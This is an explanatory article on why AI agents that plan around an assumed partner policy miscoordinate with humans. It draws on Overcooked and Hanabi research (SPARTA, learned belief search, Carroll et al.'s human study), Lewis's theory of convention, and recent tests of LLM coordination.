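# AI assistants that plan on a policy the human never agreed to

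## What does it mean to plan on a policy the human never agreed to?

An AI system that works with a person often has to choose its next action before it knows what the person will do. Many systems use a model of the person to predict their next moves, then choose the action that best fits the prediction. This works well when the model is right, but if the person acts differently, the plan can fail badly even when both sides were behaving sensibly.

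*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example with two cooks, one human and one AI. One soup is ready and needs a plate, and another pot still needs an onion. The kitchen's layout makes the human better placed to fill pots and the assistant better placed to deliver soup, so the best division of labour is for the human to turn round and fetch the onion while the assistant plates the soup. But the human is standing near the plates and reaches for one. The assistant still expects the human to fetch the onion, so it keeps moving towards its own supply of plates. As a result, both cooks are trying to plate the same soup and neither is fetching the onion.

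The assistant's plan was the best one available to two cooks in that kitchen, but it required both of them to follow it, and the human had never adopted it.

The kitchen comes from a research version of the video game *Overcooked*. Players put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, tip the soup into a dish and carry it to a serving area, which earns the team 20 points. They repeat this as often as they can before time runs out. On each step a player moves in one of four directions, stands still, or interacts with whatever is in front, for example by picking up an onion. Both players see the whole kitchen, but they cannot send each other messages. In cramped kitchens the cooks collide, and in one layout neither cook can serve a dish alone. Some later versions add tomatoes.

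### Policies, beliefs and best responses

A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does, or the probability of each action, in every situation it can meet. In *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026), the situation includes everything the agent has observed and done so far in the episode, so "fetch onions unless my partner is already fetching them" counts as one policy even though the behaviour changes.

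Besides its own policy, the assistant needs a guess at the human's, called the assumed partner policy. The planner uses this guess to predict what the human will do next and to infer the human's plan from what they have already done. For example, if only a cook who means to serve would walk towards the plates, a step towards them shows that the cook means to serve. If the guess is wrong, both the predictions and the inferences become unreliable.

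A cautious planner can allow for several possibilities by keeping a belief, which is a probability distribution over whatever it cannot observe, such as hidden cards or its partner's policy. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 1996) describes a simple version for two agents who must both go left or both go right. Each agent starts with an imaginary count of one for each direction and adds one to the matching count whenever it sees its partner move. After one move to the left, the counts are two for left and one for right, so the agent gives "left" a probability of two thirds next time.

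Whatever the planner believes, it then computes a best response, the policy that earns the most against the partner policy it has assumed. Write $J(\pi, \pi')$ for the average total reward when one player follows $\pi$ and the other follows $\pi'$. If the human's true policy is $\pi_H$ and the planner's guess is $\hat{\pi}_H$, the planner chooses

$$\pi_A = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \hat{\pi}_H).$$

The assistant expects to earn $J(\pi_A, \hat{\pi}_H)$, where $\hat{\pi}_H$ is the policy it assumes the human follows, but it earns $J(\pi_A, \pi_H)$, where $\pi_H$ is the human's actual policy. It can't detect the difference from its own calculation. Planners that search for improvements on a blueprint, a joint policy that all the players have supposedly agreed on before play, also assume that the other players will follow the expected policy.

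### Conventions

"Agreed" is slightly misleading here, because people often coordinate without agreeing to anything. David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention* gives the classic account of how they do it, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still treats that account as arguably the received view in philosophy.

Lewis starts from a coordination problem, a situation in which people gain by coordinating and can do so in more than one way. In the restaurant example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two friends want to have dinner together at either Luigi's or Fabio's. They like both places equally and care only about meeting. For Lewis, a regularity in how a group handles such a recurring situation is a convention if:

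- everyone follows it;
- everyone expects everyone else to follow it;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that everyone follow it, provided at least all but one do;
- there is a rival regularity, incompatible with the first, which everyone would prefer in the same way if all but one followed that one instead.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Some later philosophers think this requirement is too strong. The standard example is driving on the right in the United States. No driver has a reason to switch sides while the others keep to the right, and driving on the left would have worked just as well.

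Nothing on Lewis's list requires a promise or a meeting. He intended this partly because of language. As Bertrand Russell had pointed out, people who couldn't yet speak could hardly have met and agreed on what words mean. An assistant and a new human partner may share a goal and have several good ways to reach it. The problem is that they have no habit of following the same one and no well-founded expectation that the other will, rather than that they lack a contract.

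AI researchers use the word "convention" more loosely. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) defines it as a joint policy, with one rule for each player, and does not require common knowledge. Sriraman and colleagues define it as a set of policies that earn a high reward when paired with each other. These sets can overlap, so a partner who speaks both English and French belongs to two conventions. In all these versions, a convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it works only if both partners follow it.

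That last condition matters because many differences in behaviour are harmless. Sarkar and colleagues show two teams of cooks who divide the work identically but walk different routes. A cook from one team can replace a cook from the other, and the soup still gets served. The difference is not harmless if the assistant has learned to receive onions from its right and the human brings them from the left.

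Even a clever planner often can't work out which convention its partner will use, because the task doesn't determine it. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten identical levers and score a point only if they pull the same one. Knowing all ten perfect joint plans doesn't help, because each stranger can still only choose at random, and they match one time in ten. Theorists have tried to get further by reasoning alone, but the best-known attempt, by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten in 1988, still has the two hungry friends each choose a restaurant at random.

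Real people do much better than that, but they use information from outside the game. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a friend in New York if the two could not confer, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station. People also use past experience, as when the friends go to Luigi's because they went there last time. An assistant that has practised only with copies of itself has no shared history with the person it is helping.

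Sometimes the rules of a task leave only one sensible choice. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) separates behaviour that depends on the rules from behaviour that depends on convention, using a small game in which two players must again pull the same lever. When only one lever earns a reward, any sensible partner will pull it. When two levers earn the same reward, a planner has to know its partner's convention. Most real tasks mix the two situations. Conventions can also differ in quality, as Sriraman and colleagues stress, so a team may have settled on a poor way of working that a newcomer could improve, if the others are able to change.

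### Hanabi, where actions carry messages

In the kitchen, the assistant mostly needs to predict what its partner will do. The card game Hanabi depends more on interpreting what a partner has already done, which is why so much of the research uses it. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a test for AI.

Two to five players cooperate to build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each running in order from 1 to 5. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player does one of three things:

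- **Hint.** Name a colour or a rank and point out all the cards in another player's hand that match. This uses up one of eight shared tokens.
- **Discard.** Throw away a card to recover a token.
- **Play.** Put a card down. If it does not fit the next place on its stack, the card is lost and the team loses one of three lives.

A perfect score is 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero, but much of the research credits it for the cards already played, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

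There are too few tokens to tell everyone exactly what they hold, so good players infer more from a hint than it states. Suppose a player's partner points at one of the player's cards and says "red". Interpreted literally, with no inference about why the partner chose the hint, the card is red and could be any rank. But the partner is unlikely to use a token on a useless card, so the player concludes that the card can be played now, and plays it. Bard and colleagues note that even beginners do this in their first game.

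The inference is only as good as the assumption about the partner, as experiments that change the partner show. In self-play, an agent trains or plays with copies of itself, while in cross-play it plays with a partner from a separate training run. Hu and colleagues tested one kind of Hanabi agent both ways, and it averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one pairing of agents that had each done very well in self-play, one hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second".

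Human experts also have elaborate conventions, but theirs come closer to an actual agreement. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) studied two-player games from an online community that publishes and teaches its system. For each of 9,017 plays, they computed the chance of failure from literal information alone. The actual failure rate was about 26 percentage points lower. Some of that difference could simply reflect partners hinting at playable cards, as they acknowledge, but it gives an idea of how much meaning a well-practiced pair can convey with a hint that an outsider would miss.

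### Expecting 8 and receiving 1

How much harm a wrong assumption does depends on the kind of game. Carroll and colleagues show this with two small decision trees in which the AI goes left or right, and then the human does.

In the cooperative tree, the AI and the human share every reward. The best outcome, worth 8, is down the AI's left branch, so the AI goes left, assuming that the human will aim for it too. The human instead chooses the branch that leads to 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

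The tree beside it is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The AI assumes that the human will hurt it as much as possible, so it goes right, where its worst possible reward is 3. The human then makes a mistake, and the AI gets 7.

Both planners wrongly assumed a perfect human, but the competitive planner benefited from the error. It had planned for the most damaging reply, so any other reply could only raise its result above 3. The cooperative planner's 8 depended on the most helpful reply, and any other could only lower it.

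A planner can do better by asking how likely the good reply is. If the human makes the hoped-for turn with probability $p$, going left is worth

$$8p + 1(1 - p) = 1 + 7p$$

on average. Suppose, to pick a number, that going right were worth a safe 4 whatever the human did. Then going left pays only if $p$ is above $3/7$, or about 43%. With $p$ at 40% the left branch averages 3.8, slightly worse than the safe option, while a planner that has assumed full cooperation still expects 8.

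Agents trained only against themselves can beat strangers at chess or two-player poker but flounder as teammates, for a related reason. In a two-player zero-sum game, as Bard and colleagues explain, different equilibria (sets of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) are interchangeable. A player can follow its half of one while the opponent follows half of another, and neither loses by it. In the restaurant example, mixing equilibria this way leaves one friend at Luigi's while the other waits at Fabio's.

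### Three ways to depart from the assumed policy

People can depart from an assumed policy for quite different reasons, and the sensible reaction depends on the reason.

The person may be following a different convention from the assistant's. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) mentions two agents who meet head-on and have to get past each other. They can pass on either side, and a good partner switches if the human clearly prefers one. Neither is making a mistake, and in the simplest cases neither loses anything by giving way.

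The person may instead be following roughly the expected plan, but more slowly or less skilfully. Carroll and colleagues saw signs of this with a planner that computed the best joint route for both cooks. It assumed optimal movement, but human play is much slower. In such cases the assistant needs to allow more time or take over some of the work, because switching conventions would not help. A planner that treats every step as deliberate may also mistake a slow partner's pause for a change of plan.

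The hardest case, to my mind's-eye version of any busy kitchen at least, is a person who wants something else.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen with orders for onion soup and tomato soup. Onion soup takes fewer moves, so the assistant has only practised with partners who cook it. When a human who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the assistant adds onions to the pot, and the mixture is worth nothing. The shared reward in the assistant's model didn't quite match the human's own, so even an assistant with a model of every efficient way to make onion soup would make this mistake.

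The cook who reached for a plate at the start could be any of these people, because one step towards the plates is consistent with each of them. Perhaps that cook always serves whatever is nearest and leaves the onions to others, or didn't spot the better plan, or just likes serving.

Watching a person for longer may not reveal what they want either. Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed human policy there is some hidden reward under which that policy is part of an equilibrium, with the human pursuing the hidden reward and the assistant pursuing the official one. This is weaker than it sounds, since a hidden reward of zero everywhere is enough, and a person who cares about nothing has no reason to change their policy. But the result still means that a slow cook and a cook who enjoys dawdling can look the same. To tell them apart, an assistant needs some prior idea of what people plausibly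 want, or it has to ask.

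## How does a planner use its model of the partner, and where does it break?

To learn anything from a partner's move, a planner has to know in which situations the partner would have made it. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes SPARTA, short for Search for Partially Observing Teams of Agents, a Hanabi program that works this out exactly, one possible hand at a time. This makes it easy to see where the partner model enters the calculation and how a wrong model affects it. The success of search in competitive games such as Go and poker inspired the method, which also resembles the way people play Hanabi. Bard and colleagues had observed that human players usually start from a convention and then look for their own best move, assuming that their partners will follow the convention.

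### One turn of SPARTA

Before the game, the players agree on a blueprint, which can be a hand-written program or a trained neural network. In the simplest version, only one player searches for better moves. The others make the blueprint's move on every turn, and everyone knows this.

Since the planner can't see its own cards, it keeps a list of every hand it might be holding, with a probability for each. In two-player Hanabi, the list can contain nearly 10 million hands. When the partner moves, the planner computes, for each hand on the list, the move the blueprint would have chosen for a partner who saw that hand. If that move differs from the partner's actual move, the planner sets the hand's probability to zero. It then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.

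This is Bayes' rule. Write $b(h)$ for the probability of hand $h$ before the partner's move $a$, and $\pi_b(a \mid h)$ for the probability that the blueprint gives to that move when the hidden hand is $h$. The new belief is

$$b'(h) = \frac{b(h)\,\pi_b(a \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} b(h')\,\pi_b(a \mid h')}.$$

SPARTA's blueprint picks a single move in each situation, so $\pi_b(a \mid h)$ is always 1 or 0. The planner also uses the game's rules to eliminate possible hands. A card that has just come into view can't be in the planner's hand, and a hint of "red" removes every hand without a red card in the indicated position.

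On its own turn, the planner draws a hand from this belief and simulates each legal action, of which Hanabi has about 20. After each action, it plays out the rest of the game with every player, itself included, following the blueprint. It repeats these rollouts for many hands and averages the final scores for each action. Once every action has had at least 100 rollouts, it saves time by dropping those that are clearly behind.

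It then takes the action with the highest average, as long as that action beats the blueprint's move by more than 0.05 points. Otherwise, it makes the blueprint's move. The planner searches over only its next action, since looking further ahead would take far more computation.

Even this short search raised scores considerably. SmartBot, a hand-written Hanabi program, averages 22.99 points out of 25 when it plays with a copy of itself. When one of the two players searched, the team averaged 24.21, and its share of perfect games rose from 29.6% to 59.1%. The best version of SPARTA reached 24.61, a record in 2019.

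### Interpreting the past and predicting the future

The planner uses the blueprint as the assumed partner policy twice in each turn, to interpret the partner's last move in the belief update and to generate the partner's next moves in the rollouts.

A human can match the blueprint in one of these roles and depart from it in the other. One player might give hints exactly as the blueprint would but interpret other people's hints literally. The planner would read this player's hints correctly and so have correct beliefs about its own hand. But when it hinted at one of the player's cards, expecting them to play it, they would only note the colour and keep the card, and the planner would have used a hint token without gaining the point it expected. Another player might play every hinted card promptly but give hints whenever they can't think of anything better to do. The planner would predict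 this player's responses correctly but misinterpret their hints.

Assuming that the partner will follow the blueprint on future turns limits the method even among cooperating bots. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Fickinger, Hu and colleagues, 2021) calls this a "critical limitation", because some moves pay off only if the partner also departs from the blueprint on the next turn, and a planner that assumes otherwise can't find them. The paper's own method searches for such joint departures, using only information that both players have. In a harder version of Hanabi, with two hint tokens instead of eight, it scored slightly higher than SPARTA (23.76 against 23.67). In the experiments, the researchers ran the search once and gave the resulting policy to both players. That works for two programs on the same computer, but a human would have to accept and carry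 out a new policy in the middle of the game.

### What the guarantee requires

SPARTA comes with a theorem. If $V$ is the team's expected score, then

$$V(\text{search}) - V(\text{blueprint}) \ge -\frac{2T\Delta|A|}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Here $T$ is the largest number of turns in a game, $\Delta$ is the width of the range of possible scores, $|A|$ is the number of actions, and $N$ is the number of rollouts per turn. The right-hand side is negative, so search may lower the team's score, but the possible loss shrinks towards zero as the planner runs more rollouts.

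The bound is extremely loose at realistic settings. With a range of 25 points, 20 actions, 50 turns and 10,000 rollouts per turn, the theorem allows a loss of 500 points, though the maximum score is 25. Reducing that to one point would take 2.5 billion rollouts per turn. SPARTA's measured gains are much better evidence that it works in practice. The theorem is interesting here for its proof, which shows exactly what the planner needs to get right about its partner.

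The proof starts with a single decision. Let $Q(a)$ be the true expected score if the planner takes action $a$ and everyone follows the blueprint afterwards, and let $\hat{Q}(a)$ be the planner's estimate from its rollouts. The planner chooses the action $\hat{a}$ with the highest estimate. Call the blueprint's action $a_b$. The difference between them is

$$Q(\hat{a}) - Q(a_b) = [Q(\hat{a}) - \hat{Q}(\hat{a})] + [\hat{Q}(\hat{a}) - \hat{Q}(a_b)] + [\hat{Q}(a_b) - Q(a_b)].$$

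The middle bracket can't be negative, because $\hat{a}$ has the highest estimate. The other two are estimation errors. So the planner loses at most twice its largest estimation error, which is on average no more than $\Delta|A|/\sqrt{N}$ by standard results about averages of bounded random numbers.

The rest of the proof adds up the possible loss from each turn. Suppose the planner searches for the first few turns and then goes back to the blueprint. Searching for one more turn lowers the expected return by at most $2\Delta|A|/\sqrt{N}$, so searching throughout the game lowers it by at most $T$ times as much.

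Both parts assume that the partner follows the blueprint. The rollouts estimate $Q(a)$ correctly only if the planner draws hidden hands with the right probabilities, which requires that the partner's past moves came from the blueprint. $Q(a)$ is the right quantity to estimate only if the partner keeps following the blueprint. The turn-by-turn argument also assumes this, since it repeatedly compares games in which everyone returns to the blueprint.

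A small extension of the proof shows what happens otherwise. Suppose that the partner model is wrong, so that even with unlimited rollouts the planner could misjudge the value of an action by up to $\varepsilon$ points. Let $V_H$ be the expected score with the actual human, and compare searching with simply playing the planner's half of the blueprint. The same steps give

$$V_H(\text{search}) - V_H(\text{blueprint}) \ge -2T\left(\varepsilon + \frac{\Delta|A|}{\sqrt{N}}\right).$$

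More rollouts shrink the second term but don't change $\varepsilon$. They give the planner a more precise estimate of how well it would do with the partner it models rather than the actual human.

Lerer and colleagues consider perfect knowledge of the partner a reasonable assumption for self-driving cars from a single company, or for robots that work as a team in a factory. They leave imperfect partner models to future work.

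### When no possible hand is left

The belief update removes every hand with which the blueprint would have made a different move. If the partner makes a move that the blueprint would not have made with any hand on the list, the update removes them all. The denominator in Bayes' rule is then zero, and the planner has no hands left to use in its rollouts. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* that even slight departures from the blueprint can cause this.

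This is misspecification, which means the partner's true policy is not among those the planner considers possible. SPARTA considers only one policy for the partner.

An empty belief is easy to notice. A belief that still includes a few hands but not the real one is arguably worse, because the planner continues as usual. Later evidence can't restore the real hand, since each update multiplies its previous probability, which is already zero.

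Lerer and colleagues let both players search, with each wrongly assuming that the other was just following the blueprint. This misunderstanding is mild, because both players have the same blueprint and each departs from it only when its own calculation favours another move. Even so, some players ended up with empty beliefs, and the researchers had to add two repairs.

One repair puts some uncertainty about the partner's strategy into the belief update, so that an unexpected move makes a hand unlikely without ruling it out. The other raises the threshold for departing from the blueprint, so that a player does so only for a larger expected gain. The test used SmartBot as the blueprint, and these were the average scores:

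| Uncertainty about the partner | Depart for any gain | Gain above 0.1 | Gain above 0.2 | Gain above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.41 | 23.62 | 24.18 | 24.02 |
| 10% | 14.22 | 23.48 | 24.12 | 24.01 |
| 20% | 13.69 | 22.41 | 23.57 | 23.83 |

SmartBot scored 22.99 without search and 24.21 when one player searched. When both players searched and departed from the blueprint for any gain at all, they scored almost nine points less than they did without search. Each departure looked like an improvement to the player who made it, but it misled the other player about their own cards.

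The scores in the first column already include the added uncertainty, which kept the beliefs from emptying but didn't fix the low scores. Adding more lowered them slightly. Most of the improvement came from the higher threshold. A player who departs from the blueprint less often gives its partner fewer false clues, so it makes sense to save departures for moves that gain a lot. The best combination scored 24.18, and no setting beat having just one player search.

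I would be wary of reading 24.18 as good news for people, though.

In the test, both players had the higher threshold. A designer can raise the assistant's threshold so that a human who knows the blueprint can still understand its moves, but nobody can set the human's threshold. The uncertainty also applied only to the belief update, while each simulated partner in the rollouts still followed the blueprint exactly.

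Bots can solve this better by agreeing on even more. In SPARTA's multi-agent version, each player reruns its partner's search, using the same random numbers, to find out which hands would have led to the partner's move. In Facebook AI's (2019) example, Alice can see Bob's cards but Bob can't, so to understand his move she has to work out how he would have accounted for hands that she knows he doesn't hold. With a limit on how many possibilities the players consider, this method raised SmartBot's score to 24.48, but it took roughly a thousand times as many rollouts as single-agent search. It also doesn't work with human partners, because the planner can't rerun their reasoning.

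### A hint that means nothing

An example with a single card shows what the added uncertainty can and can't do. Suppose the planner holds a card that is playable with probability 1/2. Under the blueprint, the partner hints at the card exactly when it is playable. The partner hints at it, and the planner becomes certain that it can play the card.

But the human tosses a coin to decide whether to hint, regardless of the card, instead of following the blueprint. The hint therefore carries no information about whether the card is playable, and the true probability is still 1/2.

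Now suppose that the planner allows for this a little. It assumes that the partner follows the blueprint 95% of the time and tosses a coin the other 5%. If the card is playable, the chance of a hint is $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.975$. If it is not, the chance is $0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.025$. Since the two cases were equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{playable} \mid \text{hint}) = \frac{0.975}{0.975 + 0.025} = 0.975.$$

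The planner no longer rules out an unplayable card, so its belief can't become empty. It is still far too confident.

Suppose that a successful play gains 1 point and a failed one loses 2. The overconfident planner expects to gain $0.975 - 0.05 = 0.925$ points by playing the card, but with this human it loses half a point on average. It should play only if the card is playable with probability above 2/3. To decide against playing after a hint, it would have to assume that the partner tosses a coin more than two thirds of the time. A planner that assumed this would also ignore hints from a partner who did follow the blueprint, and would pass up a certain point each time.

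Because the 5% is fixed, the planner also can't learn that its model of the partner is wrong. Suppose three hinted cards in a row turn out to be unplayable. If the model were right, each failure would have one chance in 40, and all three together one in 64,000. For a human who tosses coins, the chance of all three is one in eight. The failures are very strong evidence against the model, but the planner still gives the fourth hint as much weight as the first. To learn from them, it would need a belief about the partner as well as about the cards, like the belief over a partner's current skill in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026).

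Random hinting is also a fairly mild mistake. A human might hint at cards to warn the planner not to discard them, and none of those cards might be ready to play. The true probability that a hinted card is playable would then be zero, while the planner's estimate would still be 0.975. People who follow another convention depart from the blueprint systematically, and a model that only adds a little randomness to the blueprint cannot represent that.

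### Learning the belief from games

*Learned Belief Search* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) replaced the exact list of hands with a neural network. The main aim was speed, but the change also gets rid of most empty beliefs.

The researchers let copies of the blueprint play many games and train the network to predict a player's hidden hand from what that player has seen. The network predicts one card at a time, from oldest to newest. During a game, the planner draws complete hands from the network, throws out any that the visible cards and past hints make impossible, and uses the rest for rollouts. It never removes a hand merely because the partner's move was unexpected. If the network produces too few legal hands, the planner makes the blueprint's move.

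It rarely has to, and did so in only 0.0083% of games in the version that simulates a limited number of moves and then estimates the rest of the score. With 16 simulated moves, the planner averaged 24.48 points, compared with 24.52 for SPARTA and 24.08 for the blueprint alone, and it took 47 seconds per game instead of 215.

So far, the partner has always followed the blueprint. The network learned what hints mean from games in which every hint came from the blueprint. If the hinted card was playable in all those games, the network will tend to predict a playable card after a human's random hint too. Removing illegal hands doesn't help, because a legal hand can still be a bad guess. The learned version makes the same assumption about the partner as SPARTA, but the assumption comes from the training data, where it is harder to see than in SPARTA's update rule.

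Hu and colleagues state that the network's beliefs are accurate only if the other players follow the blueprint. When they repeated the experiment of letting both players search independently, the score fell from 24.48 to 24.34. This drop is much smaller than SPARTA's fall to 14, but the two tests are not comparable because the 2021 players started from a stronger blueprint and departed from it only for gains above 0.05 points. The SPARTA results show how much such a threshold can matter.

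The 2022 paper on playing with humans makes a stronger case for learned beliefs. It describes them as critical when real moves differ from the predicted ones, because the network can often generalise to such games, possibly in part because its training data include some exploration, where players occasionally try other moves. The argument is reasonable, but the experiments didn't test it separately, because the agent also used search regularised towards human play and the researchers couldn't collect enough games with people to test each component.

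Another option is to train the belief network on games from several policies. Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, tried this with 13 Hanabi bots that play almost perfectly with copies of themselves but average only about 6.3 points with one another. They trained on six of the bots and kept the other seven as unfamiliar partners. An agent trained as a best response to the six scored 10.29 with the unfamiliar bots. Adding search raised this to 11.32 with a belief network trained on one bot, and to 12.01 with one trained on all six.

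A broader belief probably helps, although the evidence for the difference between the two is fairly weak ($p \approx 0.08$). The score of 12 points is also only about half of what the bots score with their own copies. In a second agent, which already used the broader belief, adding search with a one-bot belief lowered the score from 12.36 to 12.03, a small drop compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Still, SPARTA's theorem does not rule out such a loss, because the partners are not following the planner's blueprint.

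### The same mistake in language models

Language models don't usually keep an explicit list of possible hands, but they can make the same mistake in their reasoning. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested several models in a small two-player game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal without losing points by switching a light on or off, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can also back out for a small reward.

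Removing the wall guarantees 5 points. If Bob interprets the light correctly with probability $q$ and always guesses, signalling earns $20q - 10$ on average, so it beats removing the wall only if $q$ is above 75%. The players have never agreed on what the light means, so $q$ is 50% unless there is some other reason to expect a match.

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, acknowledged in its written reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning of "light on", but still chose it to mean the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural meaning was the dog.

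The researchers saw much the same thing in a small version of Hanabi. A common failure involved the Good Touch Principle, Hanabi players' name for hinting only at cards the team will eventually play. The model receiving the hint assumed that its partner had followed this principle, but the partner hadn't.

More capable models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. The title of *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) suggests a more favourable conclusion. That paper's agents write a policy as a program, can test it in self-play, and are told not to rely on private conventions. Hayler and colleagues also told their agents to aim for high scores with other partners, so the instruction alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

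### Why search can still help with people

A planner with a poor model of its partner may still do better with search than without it, because some moves are mistakes whatever convention the partner follows. In Hanabi, for example, each colour has only one 5, so a team that discards it can no longer complete that stack. Without search, an agent in an unfamiliar position may make such a mistake, but simulating a few moves is often enough to reveal it, according to the 2022 paper.

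Facebook AI reported that in informal tests, search made its bots more robust in unexpected situations, including games with people. It gave no scores for those games, and all of its published results came from teams of bots that shared a blueprint and a search method.

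## How do such agents perform with people in cooperative games?

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people to cook with three kinds of agent. Before that, they tested a larger set of agents with a simulated human in five *Overcooked* kitchens:

- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook quicker access to a different part of the job, as in the example of the onion and the plate.
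- In Coordination Ring, both cooks travel round a loop between two opposite corners.
- Forced Coordination puts the cooks in separate areas, so neither can serve a soup alone.
- In Counter Circuit, the quickest method is to pass onions across a counter, which is less obvious than carrying them round it.

The researchers built the simulated humans from recordings of people playing together, about 16 games per kitchen. They split the recordings in two and trained a neural network on each half to predict a player's next action, a method called behaviour cloning. They used one clone to train agents and kept the other as the human proxy, which partnered the agents in the tests. An agent trained with a clone therefore played with a different partner in the test, although the two clones were probably more alike than a clone and a real person.

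The self-play agent learned by trial and error with copies of itself. For the population agent, three networks learned together, and the researchers regularly replaced the worst with an altered copy of the best. A third agent learned with the training clone as its partner. In most kitchens it had to start in self-play, because agents that trained with a competent clone from the start tended to leave all the cooking to the clone.

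The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with themselves. When paired with the human proxy, they struggled to match even a plain clone, which only copies what people tend to do. The agent trained with a clone did much better with the proxy.

A wrong assumption about the partner doesn't explain the whole drop, since the proxy was also a weaker cook. If $\pi_S$ is the self-play agent's policy and $\pi_H$ the partner's, the drop has two parts:

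$$J(\pi_S, \pi_S) - J(\pi_S, \pi_H) = \left[J(\pi_S, \pi_S) - \max_{\pi} J(\pi, \pi_H)\right] + \left[\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \pi_H) - J(\pi_S, \pi_H)\right].$$

The first bracket is the score the team loses because of the partner's limits, even with the best possible assistant. The second is the score it loses because this assistant doesn't fit this partner. To estimate the best possible score, the researchers trained another agent directly with the proxy. That agent scored far above the self-play agent, so the second loss was large too.

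### A planner that replans after every step

The joint planner had no training. It worked out the quickest routes for both cooks between every pair of positions, then searched over larger steps such as "get an onion", up to three deliveries ahead. It made the first move of the best joint plan, checked what its partner had done, and computed a new plan for both of them.

This planner scored higher than the self-play agent when paired with a copy of itself. It did much worse with the proxy, scoring far below what a planner could achieve if it knew the proxy's policy. Much of the loss seemed to come from timing, because it planned for optimal movement.

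Replanning doesn't correct this. Suppose the partner is four steps from the pot but moves only every other turn. The planner predicts that the onion will arrive in four turns, but it takes eight. Two turns later, the partner is three steps away, and the planner predicts three more turns when it will take six. Each new plan starts from the partner's true position but still overestimates their speed.

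A planner given the proxy's exact policy scored well above the joint planner. When it was given the training clone instead, it lost this advantage. The planner and the proxy often got stuck repeating the same moves until the run ended, and scored little or nothing.

The cooks got stuck in a loop because every agent in the planning experiment was deterministic, which kept the search computationally manageable. The proxy always took its most likely action. If the kitchen returns to an earlier state and both cooks choose their actions from the state alone, they will repeat what they did last time and return to that state again. A person would probably try something else. With even a 1-in-20 chance per turn of breaking it, the loop would last 20 turns on average.

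So the near-zero scores largely result from the setup. They don't show that a rough model of a person is worse than none, especially since the learning agent did well after training with a clone built from the same recordings. In that experiment, the clones still chose each action at random according to its probability, and a rule made them take a random action after three turns in the same place.

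The planning scores are also coarse. The researchers could test only two kitchens, in runs of 100 time steps, and multiplied the results by four to compare them with the 400-step games. One extra soup in a run therefore added 80 points to the reported score.

The joint planner's poor performance with the proxy is better evidence. A trained agent can fail with a new partner simply because it has never seen the situations that partner creates. A planner can compute a plan from any of those situations, yet this one still did badly when it made the wrong assumption about its partner.

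### Sixty people, and 41 discarded games

In the human test, each person played all five kitchens with either the self-play agent, the population agent or the agent trained with a clone. The clone-trained agent scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. In some cases it also did significantly better with a person than two people did together.

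The agent trained with clones of human players had a smaller advantage with real people than in the simulations. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers later improved the agents' training settings and reran the simulations but not the human test. The clones were also poor models of people in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so the agent had learned to expect the wrong behaviour there.

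The researchers discarded 41 games, out of 300 at most. Some had broken recordings. In many others, the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would make it fail, since the participants knew they were playing with an AI. The discarded games were spread fairly evenly across the agents, with 15 for the population agent, 11 for self-play and 15 for the clone-trained agent.

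Excluding these participants makes sense for measuring how well an agent helps someone who is trying to cook, but it also removes the people who behaved least like the partners the agents were trained with. When all the data were included, the clone-trained agent still did significantly better than the population agent, but its advantage over the self-play agent fell just short of significance ($p = 0.06$, compared with $0.01$ when these participants were excluded).

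The researchers also described what went wrong, though they called these observations speculative. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent had learned to use only the top pot, so it waited for the person to deliver the soup from that pot while the person was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population agents usually acted as if everyone would go round the same way for a given part of the job. When a person came the other way, the two kept colliding until the person gave way.

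The clone-trained agent was more flexible. It kept to the shorter route when carrying a plate to a finished soup, but when carrying onions it tended to take whichever route the person left open.

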